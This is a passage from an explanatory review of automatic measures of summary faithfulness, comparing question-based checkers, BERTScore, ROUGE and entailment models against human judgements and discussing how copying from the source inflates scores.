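Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested the steps separately in *QAFactEval*. They started with the best combination they could find, then changed one component at a time. The task was to decide whether a summary was entirely faithful, using SummaC, a collection of six sets of human-labeled summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing scores 50%. The best combination scored 77.5% on the validation data.

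| Change to the best combination | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ask only about named entities, not all short noun phrases | 66.4% |
| Use a question generator trained on SQuAD (T5-base) instead of QA2D | 67.0% |
| Use the weakest of the five readers | 75.7% |
| Compare answers by F1 instead of a trained model | 71.7% |
| Keep questions that the summary itself can't answer | 73.8% |
| Don't give 0 when the source has no answer | 72.1% |
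| Make both of the last two changes | 67.4% |

The choice of question-answering model mattered least, which fits the QAGS result. Restricting the questions to named entities worsened the results most, probably because summaries contained only three on average.

The best question generator was a larger BART model trained on QA2D, the same dataset that FEQA uses. Its questions were often ungrammatical and averaged about 17 tokens, versus about 10 for the other generators. The extra words made the questions harder to read but easier to answer. For example, one summary said the pundit Paul Merson was unhappy with Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad. The best generator produced "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?", and the reader correctly answered "Townsend's call-up". A more fluent generator's question covered only what Merson was not happy with, and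 the reader answered "he shouldn't have been in the squad".

To compare answers, QAFactEval uses a model called LERC, trained on 40,000 human judgments of whether two answers mean the same thing. In an article about the band Twisted Sister, LERC gave "the band" and "Twisted Sister" a score of 0.80, where F1 would give 0. If LERC also gave 0.8 to each near-match in the bridge example and 0 to the two months, Candidate A, the faithful summary, would rise from 0.39 to 0.85 and overtake Candidate B, the false one, which would rise from 0.73 to 0.76.

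The Twisted Sister summary still failed. The reader marked "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable from the article, so the program gave it 0 and ignored the 0.80. Giving 0 to unanswerable questions helps on average, but the measure then depends on readers' labels, which are often wrong.

On the SummaC test data, QAFactEval scored 77.8% and QuestEval 68.2%. QAFactEval's accuracy was 84% on two of the six datasets. On the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labeled, it was only 63%, not much better than guessing, even with every step tuned.

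### Can the questions show where the error is?

The questions behind a score can also suggest which part of a summary is wrong. If the question about the closing date gets one answer from the summary and another from the source, the date looks wrong. Several researchers had used such mismatches to highlight errors or correct them automatically. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, were the first to test systematically whether the questions locate errors correctly.

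They ran QAFactEval and the precision half of QuestEval on summaries from XSum and CNN/DailyMail in which annotators had marked each false word. They then checked whether the measures gave low scores to the noun phrases that contained those words. One trivial baseline labels a phrase false if it contains a noun, number, adjective or pronoun that is not in the source. Another, DAE, uses an entailment model to check the grammatical links between words.

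The table gives F1 for finding the false phrases in GD21 and CLIFF, the two collections of labeled summaries. It leaves out any phrase that either question-based measure failed to check, so that these measures aren't penalized for missing it.

| Method | GD21 (XSum) | CLIFF (CNN/DailyMail) | CLIFF (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the word in the source? | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
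| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

The trivial baseline outperformed the question-based measures in every comparison at identifying which part of a summary was false. On GD21, the question-based measures were better than both baselines at deciding whether a whole summary was faithful, so they often judged the summary correctly but misidentified the false part.

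Kamoi and colleagues traced this mainly to questions that repeat errors from the summary. In one example, a summary says someone has collected matchbox labels "for the past 15 years", but the article mentions only the labels, not the 15 years. To check "matchbox labels", the program generates a question about what the person has been collecting for 15 years. A good question-answering model should return no answer, and the measure then marks the true phrase as false.

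The same thing happens with Candidate B. The earlier table used short questions, but a generator that writes long ones would ask "Who will close the Mill Road bridge until March after engineers found cracks?" A strict reader would reject this and the three other questions that mention March, and would answer "June" to the one that remains. B would then score 0 instead of 0.73. That is a better score for the sentence as a whole, but it makes all five phrases look false when only one is.

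Questions generated from a summary often inherit its errors. For the unfaithful XSum summaries from CLIFF, 93% of QAFactEval's questions contained invented material, compared with 45% of QuestEval's shorter questions. On CNN/DailyMail, QAFactEval correctly passed 93% of the true phrases when the question contained no error, but only 65% when it contained invented material.

Shorter questions repeat fewer of the summary's errors but can be too vague. In another of their examples, a summary correctly mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire. "Where was there heavy rain?" seems clear to someone who has read only the summary, but the article also mentions rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire, so a reader of the article may name those instead.

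Kamoi and colleagues tested whether better questions would solve the problem by writing 2,186 of their own for 150 summaries. For each phrase, they wrote the shortest clear question, the longest reasonable one and, where possible, some in between. None of the three lengths located errors better than QAFactEval's automatic questions. Picking the best question for each phrase afterwards improved the results significantly, so good questions usually existed, but picking them required already knowing which phrases were false.

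About 26% of the false words were not in any name or noun phrase, so neither measure could generate questions about them. These were mostly prepositions and verbs, with some punctuation. QAFactEval also filtered out the questions for about 30% of the phrases it was supposed to check.

The trivial baseline's success may partly reflect the data, since most errors in XSum summaries are extrinsic and looking for words that are absent from the source is a natural way to find them. The baseline would miss B's "March", which is in the source, and it would flag "experts", "damage" and "crossing" in Candidate A. The test sets were also small, with 46 summaries in one and 150 in each of the others, all from older summarizers. But inherited errors are a problem with any summarizer or reader, because even a perfect reader can't give a useful answer to a question with a false premise.

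### Smaller questions

A question can avoid inheriting errors if it includes only the relation it tests. In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024) split each sentence into question-and-answer pairs like those in QAPyramid, using words such as "someone" and "something" in place of the rest of the sentence. Candidate B would produce "Until when will someone close something? March". In their method, QASemConsistency, a person or a model decides whether the source supports each pair rather than answering the question, so no step compares the wording of two answers.

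They illustrate the difference with an article about a man who had measles when he died. A post-mortem could not establish whether measles had killed him. The summary says that he died of measles and that the post-mortem failed to show how he caught it. Questions generated in the older way repeat these mistakes, and only one of five passes. With the smaller question-answer pairs, seven of twelve pass. For example, "Who died? A man" passes, while "How did someone die? From measles" fails.

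Annotators agreed well on these small decisions, with a Fleiss' kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) of 0.72 on 74 XSum summaries from CLIFF. The original annotators, who marked false words directly, had a kappa of 0.35. For 27% of the verbs and similar words, some pairs were supported and others were not, which a single verdict on the whole clause would not show.

GPT-4o judged the pairs from these summaries with a balanced accuracy of 76%. The question format seems to help: when Cattan and colleagues turned each pair into a statement, such as "John ate something", the accuracy of a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, fell from 70% to 64%. But the method omits FEQA's central step of answering the question from the source without seeing the summary's answer.

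### Question-based checkers since 2025

Newer checkers keep that step but replace the specialized models with an LLM. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) uses an LLM to generate yes/no questions from the summary and answer them from both texts. If the answers from the article and the summary are opposite, the summary is inconsistent. Yes/no questions can test verbs and causes, and their answers can be compared without matching wording. The method also checks the LLM itself, whose answers from the summary should match the answer key it wrote with the questions. Very short summaries sometimes contained too little to ask about.

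*PlainQAFact* (2025) evaluates plain-language summaries of medical research, which often explain terms that the original abstract doesn't define. FEQA would count a correct explanation as unfaithful because the answer to a question about it isn't in the source. PlainQAFact first uses GPT-4o to classify whether a sentence contains information from outside the abstract, and it can check the summary against retrieved text as well as the source. It therefore partly measures factuality rather than faithfulness.

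*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prompts an LLM to write four to ten questions from each summary, including "why" and "how" questions, and to answer them from the source. Any pair of answers with a similarity below 0.6 scores 0. The paper tests the method with two open models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, both far weaker than the best models of 2026. The table compares the larger model with QuestEval by their correlation (Kendall's tau) with human ratings of faithfulness. LongSumEval compares answers using ROUGE-1.

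| Dataset | QuestEval | LongSumEval |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news) | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| QAGS labels, CNN/DailyMail | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| QAGS labels, XSum | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Scientific papers | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Government reports | −0.18 | 0.12 |

The SummEval figures appear to be system-level correlations. That would explain why they are so much higher than the QAGS figures, since each QAGS set contains summaries from only one system. On XSum the LLM hardly improved on QuestEval. It also did poorly on government reports, perhaps because ten questions can test only a small part of a long summary. Comparing answers by embedding similarity, which should penalize paraphrase less, lowered the SummEval figure from 0.67 to 0.33.

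Nguyen and colleagues also use the mismatched answers as instructions for rewriting the summary. For summaries that started with low faithfulness scores, rewriting raised them by 28% to 47%. But LongSumEval was used both to guide the rewriting and to score the results, so some of the gain may come from fitting the summaries to its questions. Inherited errors could also do harm, because a question with a false premise can make a true phrase look wrong, and the rewriting model would then try to correct that phrase.

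## Which measure agrees best with human judgements of faithfulness?

Of the four measures, BERTScore precision against the source has the best overall record of agreement with human judgements, but its correlations with them are usually low. Entailment models often do better than any of the four. The evidence on FEQA is inconsistent. In the paper that introduced it, its scores matched human judgements far better than those of ROUGE or BERTScore, but a year later, in a study more than twice as large, they had no relation to the human labels. Other comparisons conflict in similar ways.

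### Three studies, three winners

The table compares three studies from 2020 and 2021. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for CNN/DailyMail and the second for XSum.

| | Durmus and colleagues | Maynez and colleagues | Pagnoni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts judged | 748 and 286 single sentences | XSum summaries by four systems, for 500 articles | 1,250 and 1,000 whole summaries |
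| Annotators | Five crowd workers | Three trained annotators | Three crowd workers who had passed a test |
| Human label | Share of workers who called the sentence faithful | Words that the source does not support | Share of sentences without an error |
| ROUGE compares with | Source | Reference | Reference |
| BERTScore compares with | Source | Reference | Source |
| Statistic | Pearson | Spearman | Partial Pearson |
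| ROUGE-1 | 0.12, −0.03 | 0.197 | 0.14 |
| BERTScore | 0.11, 0.10 | 0.190 | 0.27 (precision) |
| Question-based measure | 0.32, 0.26 (FEQA) | 0.044 (their own) | 0.00 (FEQA) |
| Entailment model | 0.03, −0.06 | 0.431 | 0.20 (FactCC) |

FEQA agrees best with human judgements in the first comparison, entailment in the second and BERTScore in the third. The figures in the last column come from FRANK's results table. The paper's text gives BERTScore precision a Spearman correlation of 0.35, but the table gives 0.24, and 0.35 is the Pearson correlation for CNN/DailyMail alone. FactCC has the highest Spearman correlation, at 0.30.

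None of these correlations is high. The square of a Pearson correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that can be explained by a linear relation with the other. For FEQA, which has the highest correlation at 0.32, that is only about a tenth of the variation in the human labels.

The studies also tested the measures on different kinds of sentences. Durmus and colleagues left out any sentence that copied all or part of a source sentence word for word, because such sentences are nearly always faithful. They also left out sentences that fewer than four of the five workers found meaningful. Pagnoni and colleagues kept both kinds and counted meaningless sentences as errors.

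The drop in FEQA's correlation is too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.15 to 0.37 for the 286 XSum sentences, while for FRANK's 2,250 summaries, where the correlation is 0.00, it is about −0.04 to 0.04.

### Scoring well by recognizing the summarizer

Suppose that Summarizer X is usually faithful and Summarizer Y usually isn't. People and an automatic measure each score three summaries by X and three by Y:

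| Summarizer | Human score | Measure's score |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| X | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| X | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The Pearson correlation over all six summaries is 0.79, but this comes entirely from the gap between X and Y. Within each summarizer, the correlation is 0. The measure gives X's best and worst summaries the same score, and does the same with Y's. A program that gave every summary by X a 0.7 and every summary by Y a 0.3, without reading any of them, would have a correlation of 0.96.

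A partial correlation removes this advantage. Subtracting each summarizer's average from its scores leaves human scores of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 and measure scores of 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1 for both X and Y. The correlation between these adjusted scores is 0.

Pagnoni and colleagues made this adjustment for the nine combinations of summarizer and dataset in FRANK, which had very different error rates. About 24% of BART's CNN/DailyMail summaries contained an error, compared with 97% of summaries by the worst XSum systems. When the researchers plotted FEQA's scores against human scores, the line fitted to all the summaries sloped clearly upward, but the lines fitted to the separate combinations were almost flat.

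Differences between summarizers could also have raised FEQA's agreement with human judgements in its own paper. Durmus and colleagues reported CNN/DailyMail and XSum separately, which rules out an effect from differences between the datasets, but they pooled several summarizers within each one. On CNN/DailyMail, the average share of workers who called a sentence faithful was 95% for BertSum and between 64% and 70% for the other three systems. On XSum, it was 61% for BertSum and about 40% for the other two.

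These averages imply that, if every summarizer contributed equally, scoring each sentence only by which summarizer produced it could give a correlation of at least 0.28 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.20 on XSum. FEQA's correlations were 0.32 and 0.26, so they are weak evidence that FEQA can distinguish a summarizer's faithful sentences from its unfaithful ones. The comparison doesn't prove that FEQA was only detecting which sentences came from BertSum. ROUGE and BERTScore could have picked up the same difference, but their correlations never exceeded 0.13.

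Partial correlation is a strict test because it also removes real differences between summarizers. If a measure correctly scores BertSum above the others, that doesn't raise its partial correlation, even though someone choosing a summarizer wants to know which is most faithful. FEQA may therefore still be able to rank summarizers to some extent, despite its partial correlation of 0.00 on FRANK.

FEQA also seems to have worked badly on FRANK for other reasons. Its correlation with QAGS was −0.01, although the two measures check answers against the source in nearly the same way and should agree at least a little. Pagnoni and colleagues used the original code and trained models, but they generated questions from the whole summary, whereas FEQA's designers scored one sentence at a time.

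### Which errors the measures respond to

Pagnoni and colleagues also sorted FRANK's seven types of error into three groups, recalculated each partial correlation without the errors in one group, and checked how far it fell. A large drop means that much of the measure's agreement with human judgements came from that group of errors.

- **Frame errors** give the wrong action, participant or circumstance. FactCC was the best at detecting them, followed by QAGS among the question-based measures. BERTScore had a low correlation with them, and ROUGE-L and FEQA had negative ones.
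- **Discourse errors** are wrong pronouns and wrong links between statements. The entailment model DAE was the best at these. ROUGE-L was poor, and both FEQA and QAGS had negative correlations.
- **Unverifiable content** is either absent from the article or too garbled to check. BERTScore and ROUGE-L owed most of their agreement with people to this group. FEQA had a low but positive correlation.

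Candidate B's false date is a frame error. ROUGE and BERTScore did badly on such errors in FRANK, as they did in the bridge example. FEQA's result in FRANK is more surprising because FEQA caught the date in the bridge example, though only with clear questions and a perfect reader.

Content absent from the article made up 34% to 45% of the errors in each XSum system's summaries, but only 4% to 17% on CNN/DailyMail. BERTScore's partial correlation with human judgements was lower on XSum (0.18) than on CNN/DailyMail (0.35), although this difference in errors might be expected to favour it on XSum. One likely reason is that 92% of the XSum summaries contained an error, so the human scores varied little and there was less variation for a measure to predict.

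### When the reference is unfaithful

Maynez and colleagues also had their annotators check XSum's original references, and they found hallucinations in 76.9% of them.

 The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word as hallucinated.

| Written by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen, which can copy words from the source | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
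| TConvS2S, designed for XSum | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S, trained only on XSum | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BertS2S, which starts from BERT | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| BBC journalists (the references) | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The journalists misused material from the article much less often than the systems did, but they added outside material more often than any system did. Their additions, unlike the systems', were presumably true.

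About three in four XSum references contain something that the source doesn't support, which undermines every reference-based measure as a test of faithfulness on that dataset. A candidate identical to one of these references gets a perfect score from ROUGE and BERTScore despite the unsupported content. A faithful candidate scores lower because it leaves out the unsupported name or date.

ROUGE-1 and BERTScore both gave BertS2S the highest average score of the four systems, and it was also the most faithful. They ranked the other three in the order TranS2S, TConvS2S, PtGen, which is the reverse of their order by faithfulness. The differences between those three in ROUGE and BERTScore were not statistically significant, so the reversal may be due to chance, but neither measure helped to choose between them.

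All the measures correlated less strongly with human judgements of factuality than with judgements of faithfulness. The correlation fell from 0.197 to 0.125 for ROUGE-1, from 0.190 to 0.116 for BERTScore, and from 0.431 to 0.264 for entailment.

The hallucination rates themselves are out of date, because current systems, such as those Zhou and colleagues tested on conversations, are far more faithful than those of 2020.

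### Comparing with the source instead

If references are unreliable, comparing with the source should help. Durmus and colleagues state that ROUGE against the reference correlates significantly less with faithfulness than ROUGE against the source. Their Pearson correlations don't bear this out:

| | CNN/DailyMail, source | CNN/DailyMail, reference | XSum, source | XSum, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
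| ROUGE-1 | 0.120 | 0.153 | −0.026 | 0.054 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.133 | 0.151 | −0.058 | 0.083 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.126 | 0.133 | −0.064 | 0.046 |

The reference gives the higher figure every time. For CNN/DailyMail, the Spearman correlations are higher with the source for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, and higher with the reference for ROUGE-2. Most of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and none of the XSum correlations is significant.

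Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *FFCI*, found a much larger benefit from using the source. They used the XSum labels from Maynez and colleagues, compared each summary sentence with every source sentence, and averaged the two best matches for ROUGE and the three best for BERTScore. Durmus and colleagues had averaged ROUGE over all the source sentences, most of which are unrelated to any given summary sentence. The table gives Koto and colleagues' Pearson correlations.

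| | Against the reference | Against the source |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.199 | 0.364 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.116 | 0.312 |
| BERTScore, recommended settings | 0.128 | 0.198 |
| BERTScore, settings chosen for this task | – | 0.469 |
| QAGS | – | 0.250 |

With the recommended settings, BERTScore did worse than counting shared words. It reached 0.469 only after Koto and colleagues searched 19 language models for the best model and layer. They chose both using the same labels they used to report the result, so 0.469 is probably too high. The chosen model was a version of RoBERTa with additional training on entailment, which may also account for part of the gain.

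Fischer, Remus and Biemann used the same model and layer in *Measuring Faithfulness of Abstractive Summaries* (2022). On the same XSum labels, BERTScore reached 0.501, ahead of entailment (0.366) and a question-based measure (0.228). On SummEval's 1,600 summaries, BERTScore fell to 0.17, behind entailment (0.22) and just ahead of the question-based measure (0.13).

Fischer and colleagues give two reasons for the drop. They had developed their methods with XSum in mind, and the two sets of labels mean different things. The XSum annotators marked individual words, so a summary's faithfulness score is roughly the share of its words that they left unmarked. SummEval's annotators rated the whole summary from 1 to 5.

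Labels that count words favor measures that compare words. Only one of Candidate B's 14 words is wrong, so its word-based label would be 93% faithful, which would agree with its high ROUGE and BERTScore results. Someone rating the whole sentence would probably give it a low score because the date is false.

Fischer and colleagues' other test avoids this difficulty. It uses 373 source sentences, each paired with one faithful and one unfaithful summary sentence from the same summarizer, and checks whether a measure scores the faithful one higher. Differences between datasets or summarizers therefore can't improve a measure's result. Entailment scored the faithful sentence higher 88.5% of the time, BERTScore 77.5% and the question-based measure 71.9%. Crowd workers chose correctly 83.9% of the time.

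The measures also seem to capture different aspects of faithfulness. On XSum, a weighted sum of BERTScore, entailment and the question-based measure had a Spearman correlation of 0.559 with the human labels, compared with 0.485 for BERTScore alone.

### Ranking whole summarizers

Correlations look much better when scores are averaged for each summarizer than when summaries are scored individually. Fabbri and colleagues compared measures with their experts' consistency ratings at the system level, using eleven references per article. *Consistency and Coherence from Points of Contextual Similarity* (2021) reports summary-level figures for the same dataset. Both columns give Kendall's tau, but the second uses a variant that treats ties differently.

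| | Whole summarizers | Individual summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore precision | −0.19 | 0.03 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

In SummEval, BERTScore recall correlates strongly with human judgements of consistency, while the correlations for precision and F1 are near zero or slightly negative. SummEval compares fewer than 20 summarizers, so chance alone can produce a Kendall's tau of about 0.35 in either direction. The results for precision and F1 are therefore indistinguishable from zero, and recall's lead over ROUGE-1 is only weak evidence that it measures consistency better.

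Recall's high figure is still odd, because recall barely penalizes false additions. It probably reflects a trait the more faithful summarizers share, such as copying more from the source. In FRANK, which computes BERTScore against the source and controls for the summarizer, precision did better than recall (0.27 against 0.14), as the definition of faithfulness would suggest.

For individual summaries, all five correlations with human judgements of faithfulness are close to zero. Even the Spearman correlations, which tend to be larger, are only 0.13 for ROUGE-1 and 0.10 for BERTScore F1.

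### Word overlap on hotel descriptions

Simple word matching agreed surprisingly well with human judgments in *Real-World Summarization*, a 2025 study by Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood. They tested short "highlights" that an LLM had written from hotel descriptions. For each of 120 highlights, about 20 people judged whether it contained an error, and the share who found one served as the label. The table shows each measure's Spearman correlation with these labels.

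| Measure, all against the source | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A recent entailment model | 0.67 |
| Share of the highlight's words found in the description | 0.63 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.58 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.41 |

Word overlap suits this task because a highlight is a single short sentence and a typical error is a feature that the description never mentions. In one deliberately false example, the highlight for a hotel in Dubai included a view of the Hudson River, and words such as "Hudson" have no match in the description.

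The result did not hold for a second set of 496 highlights, in which annotators marked the exact words that were wrong and classified the error. The correlation between word overlap and content absent from the description was only 0.16 in the expected direction, and for content that contradicted the description it was 0.05. These labels were less reliable than those in the first set, but the weak result for contradictions fits Candidate B's ROUGE score.

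Schmidtová and colleagues also asked three LLMs to mark errors in the 496 highlights. GPT-4o found no errors in only 21 of them, while o3-mini found none in 492. Each of the two groups of human annotators found no errors in about 288. GPT-4o was especially likely to mark a highlight as contradicting its description, doing so for 199 highlights, compared with 39 and 30 for the two human groups. Asking it to be more lenient made it mark more errors. Gemma 3 came closest to the human totals, finding no errors in 347. All three models are old by late-2026 standards, so the finding is mainly a reason to check an LLM judge against human annotators before relying on it.

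### Dialogue and clinical summaries since 2025

No measure is consistently best in newer studies either. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the measure that each study found best for summarization, but the studies don't all use the same type of correlation.

For LLM-written summaries of conversations, *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.272 between BERTScore and human ratings of faithfulness, almost the same as in FRANK. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) reports moderate correlations of 0.376 to 0.527 for ROUGE and BERTScore, but found that measures of coverage were poor measures of faithfulness, and vice versa. In that study, an LLM judge correlated best with faithfulness.

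The broadest recent comparison, *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 automatic measures on seven datasets, with sources ranging from short news articles to legal and government documents of up to 27,000 words. ROUGE and BLEU correlated weakly or negatively with human ratings. LLM judges and measures designed for summarization did substantially better, though their advantage was greatest for linguistic quality rather than accuracy.

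BERTScore gets some of its better results on medical summaries. In 2023, *Clinical Text Summarization* found that BERTScore and MEDCON, which compares medical concepts, tracked physicians' preferences for correctness better than BLEU and ROUGE-L. *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, a pilot study from December 2025, found that BERTScore agreed with experts significantly better than LLM judges did. But the experts in the pilot were mostly rating qualities like completeness, relevance and structure, so their agreement with BERTScore is little evidence of how well it detects hallucination.

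A March 2026 study of health records, *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, is less encouraging about BERTScore. Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B both averaged 0.77 on BERTScore, but experts gave them hallucination scores of 0.90 and 0.70. That difference is two-thirds of the full range of expert scores across the six models tested, which ran from 0.60 to 0.90.

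Entailment is not a safe alternative in this field. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested it on clinical trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best entailment score correlated at 0.304 with human ratings of faithfulness. Entailment was weakest on unsupported claims, which a hallucination measure should find. But with only 51 annotated summaries, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.5.

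### Why the Pyramid method is missing

None of these studies tests the Pyramid method itself against faithfulness labels. One reason is that someone would have to mark the content units in every candidate summary, and FRANK has 2,250 of them. Annotators who are going to read each summary closely can compare it with the source instead, as the annotators in these studies did.

The datasets are also unsuitable because one reference summary per article is too few for a reliable pyramid. On XSum, unsupported details in the references would become content units, and candidate summaries would score higher for repeating them.

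Researchers use Pyramid scores as the human standard for coverage, and there is little reason to expect them to track faithfulness. For the three bridge candidates, the correlation between the modified Pyramid score and the share of facts that the source supports is −0.14. Three invented sentences prove nothing about real summaries, but they show how a true summary can score low because it has poor coverage.

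SummEval comes closest to a direct test. It includes S³-pyr, a model that combines ROUGE and similar measures to predict Pyramid scores. When whole summarizers were compared, its scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.51 with human ratings of consistency but only 0.13 with ratings of relevance, the rating closest to coverage. A predictor of coverage should correlate better with relevance than with consistency. Most of the other measures there show the same pattern, so the 0.51 probably reflects a trait of the more consistent summarizers rather than any ability of S³-pyr to detect false statements.

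## Can a summary score well by copying?

A summary can score well on a source-based measure by copying the source's first sentence. In the bridge story, that sentence is "The city council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Road bridge for repairs." As a summary, it would get a word precision of 1, a BERTScore precision of 1 and, if FEQA's question-answering model makes no errors, a FEQA score of 1, but it leaves out the cracks and the June date.

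Vectara, which ranks LLMs by how often their summaries contain hallucinations, acknowledged in a 2023 FAQ that a model that only copied and pasted would get a perfect score on its *hallucination leaderboard*. A newer version uses more than 7,700 articles and limits summaries to 20% of the source's length. It reports refusals and average length beside the hallucination rate, but not how much the summaries copy from the source or how much of it they cover. In its first results, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%, while the more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. We can't tell from these figures whether the smaller model was more accurate or just stayed closer to the source's wording.

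Copying sentences from further down is riskier than copying the opening. The bridge story's second sentence mentions cracks "in two of its supports", and without the first sentence, "its" refers to nothing. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) examined 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems produced from CNN/DailyMail articles, and found broadly similar problems in 30.3% of them. In one, fragments of an article about Mount Everest ran together so that 200 climbers seemed to have died clearing up trash. Most of the problems were milder, such as a pronoun with no referent. Only about 5% of the summaries had a wrong reference or a false connection, the two types of problem that make a summary say something the source doesn't entail. Copying the first three sentences caused the fewest problems of any method.

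### Measuring how much a summary copies

The simplest measure of abstractiveness is the share of n-grams in a summary that do not occur in the source. Two others, which Grusky, Naaman and Artzi introduced in 2018, use copied fragments, the longest runs of words that the summary shares with the source:

- Copied share = total length of the fragments / words in the summary
- Density = sum of the squared lengths of the fragments / words in the summary

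The copied share is usually called "coverage", but it is unrelated to content coverage. Density is the average length of the fragment that each word belongs to, with new words counting as 0. In the bridge reference, 13 of the 14 words are copied, in fragments of 1, 1, 1, 5, 2 and 3 words, so its copied share is 13/14 and its density is (1 + 1 + 1 + 25 + 4 + 9) / 14 = 2.9.

| Summary | Faithful? | New word pairs | Copied share | Density |
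|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence of the source | Yes | 0% | 1.00 | 14.0 |
| Candidate C | Yes | 0% | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| Reference | Yes | 46% | 0.93 | 2.9 |
| Candidate B | No | 54% | 0.93 | 2.8 |
| Candidate A | Yes | 92% | 0.29 | 0.4 |

None of these measures separates B, the only false summary, from the others, which is a problem for anyone who treats abstractiveness as a warning sign. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) cubes the share of new word pairs in a summary and divides the result by the same figure for the reference. It classes a score above 2 as a high risk of hallucination and a score between 1.2 and 2 as a moderate risk. Candidate A scores 8 and Candidate B scores 1.6, so a reviewer would check A, which is true, before B.

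How much a system copies depends heavily on its training data. In the FEQA paper, Durmus and colleagues found that 35% of the sentences PtGen wrote for CNN/DailyMail were exact copies of source sentences, and another 34% were continuous fragments of a source sentence. When trained on XSum, the same system produced neither. Copying can also persist when a system summarizes articles from a different dataset. Katwe and colleagues gave XSum articles to a version of BART trained on CNN/DailyMail, and about 97% of the words in its summaries still came from the source.

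### Seven combinations of summarizer and dataset

The table shows the faithfulness labels that Durmus and colleagues collected, alongside how abstractive each system's sentences are. The systems date from 2017 to 2019.

| Dataset | Summarizer | New three-word sequences | Judged faithful | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | PtGen | 13% | 70% | 77% |
| CNN/DailyMail | FastRL | 50% | 68% | 77% |
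| CNN/DailyMail | BottomUp | 42% | 64% | 76% |
| CNN/DailyMail | BertSum | 39% | 95% | 95% |
| XSum | PtGen | 97% | 40% | 72% |
| XSum | TConvS2S | 99% | 39% | 70% |
| XSum | BertSum | 98% | 61% | 70% |

Agreement is the average share of workers who gave the more common answer. It was lower on XSum, and five workers choosing between two answers at random would average about 69%, so the XSum labels for individual sentences are not very reliable.

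All three systems in the XSum rows were more abstractive and less faithful than any in the CNN/DailyMail rows. But the datasets differ in other ways, and most XSum references contain unsupported details that a summarizer can learn to imitate. The pattern doesn't hold within CNN/DailyMail, where BertSum copied less than PtGen but was much more faithful.

The labels also exclude exact copies and unbroken pieces of the source text. If all of those were faithful, PtGen's true faithfulness rate on CNN/DailyMail would be about 91% and BottomUp's about 73%. The gap would grow from 6 points to 18, almost entirely because PtGen copies more.

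### Judging a summarizer against others that copy equally

A cleaner test keeps the model and dataset the same and changes only the amount of copying. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, sorted the training examples in Gigaword, a collection of news headlines, into quarters by the copied share of the reference and trained a separate copy of BART on each quarter. Crowd workers judged 200 summaries from each model. As the copied share rose from 50% to 61%, 74% and 87%, the faithfulness score rose from 72% to 80%, 87% and 89%.

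These four models form a control curve, which gives the faithfulness to expect from a given amount of copying. Ladhak and colleagues call a system's distance above or below the curve its effective faithfulness. They measured it for two of other researchers' methods for making summaries more faithful. Loss truncation drops the training examples on which the model has the highest loss, and DAE training uses only the words that the DAE entailment model classifies as supported. The last two columns below come from drawing straight lines between the four control models.

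| System | Copied share | Judged faithful | Expected from copying | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Both methods beat ordinary BART by three or four points, but neither beat a model that simply copied as much as they did. On the second dataset, instructions from the website wikiHow, DAE training did beat a model that copied as much. With only 200 summaries per system, differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

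The selector in the last row, Ladhak and colleagues' own method, takes the outputs of the four control models and chooses the most abstractive one that a retrained version of FactCC accepts as faithful. When they used human judgements to choose instead, 98% of the chosen summaries were faithful, and the copied share was only 64%. The control models therefore usually produced a faithful paraphrase, but it was difficult to recognize.

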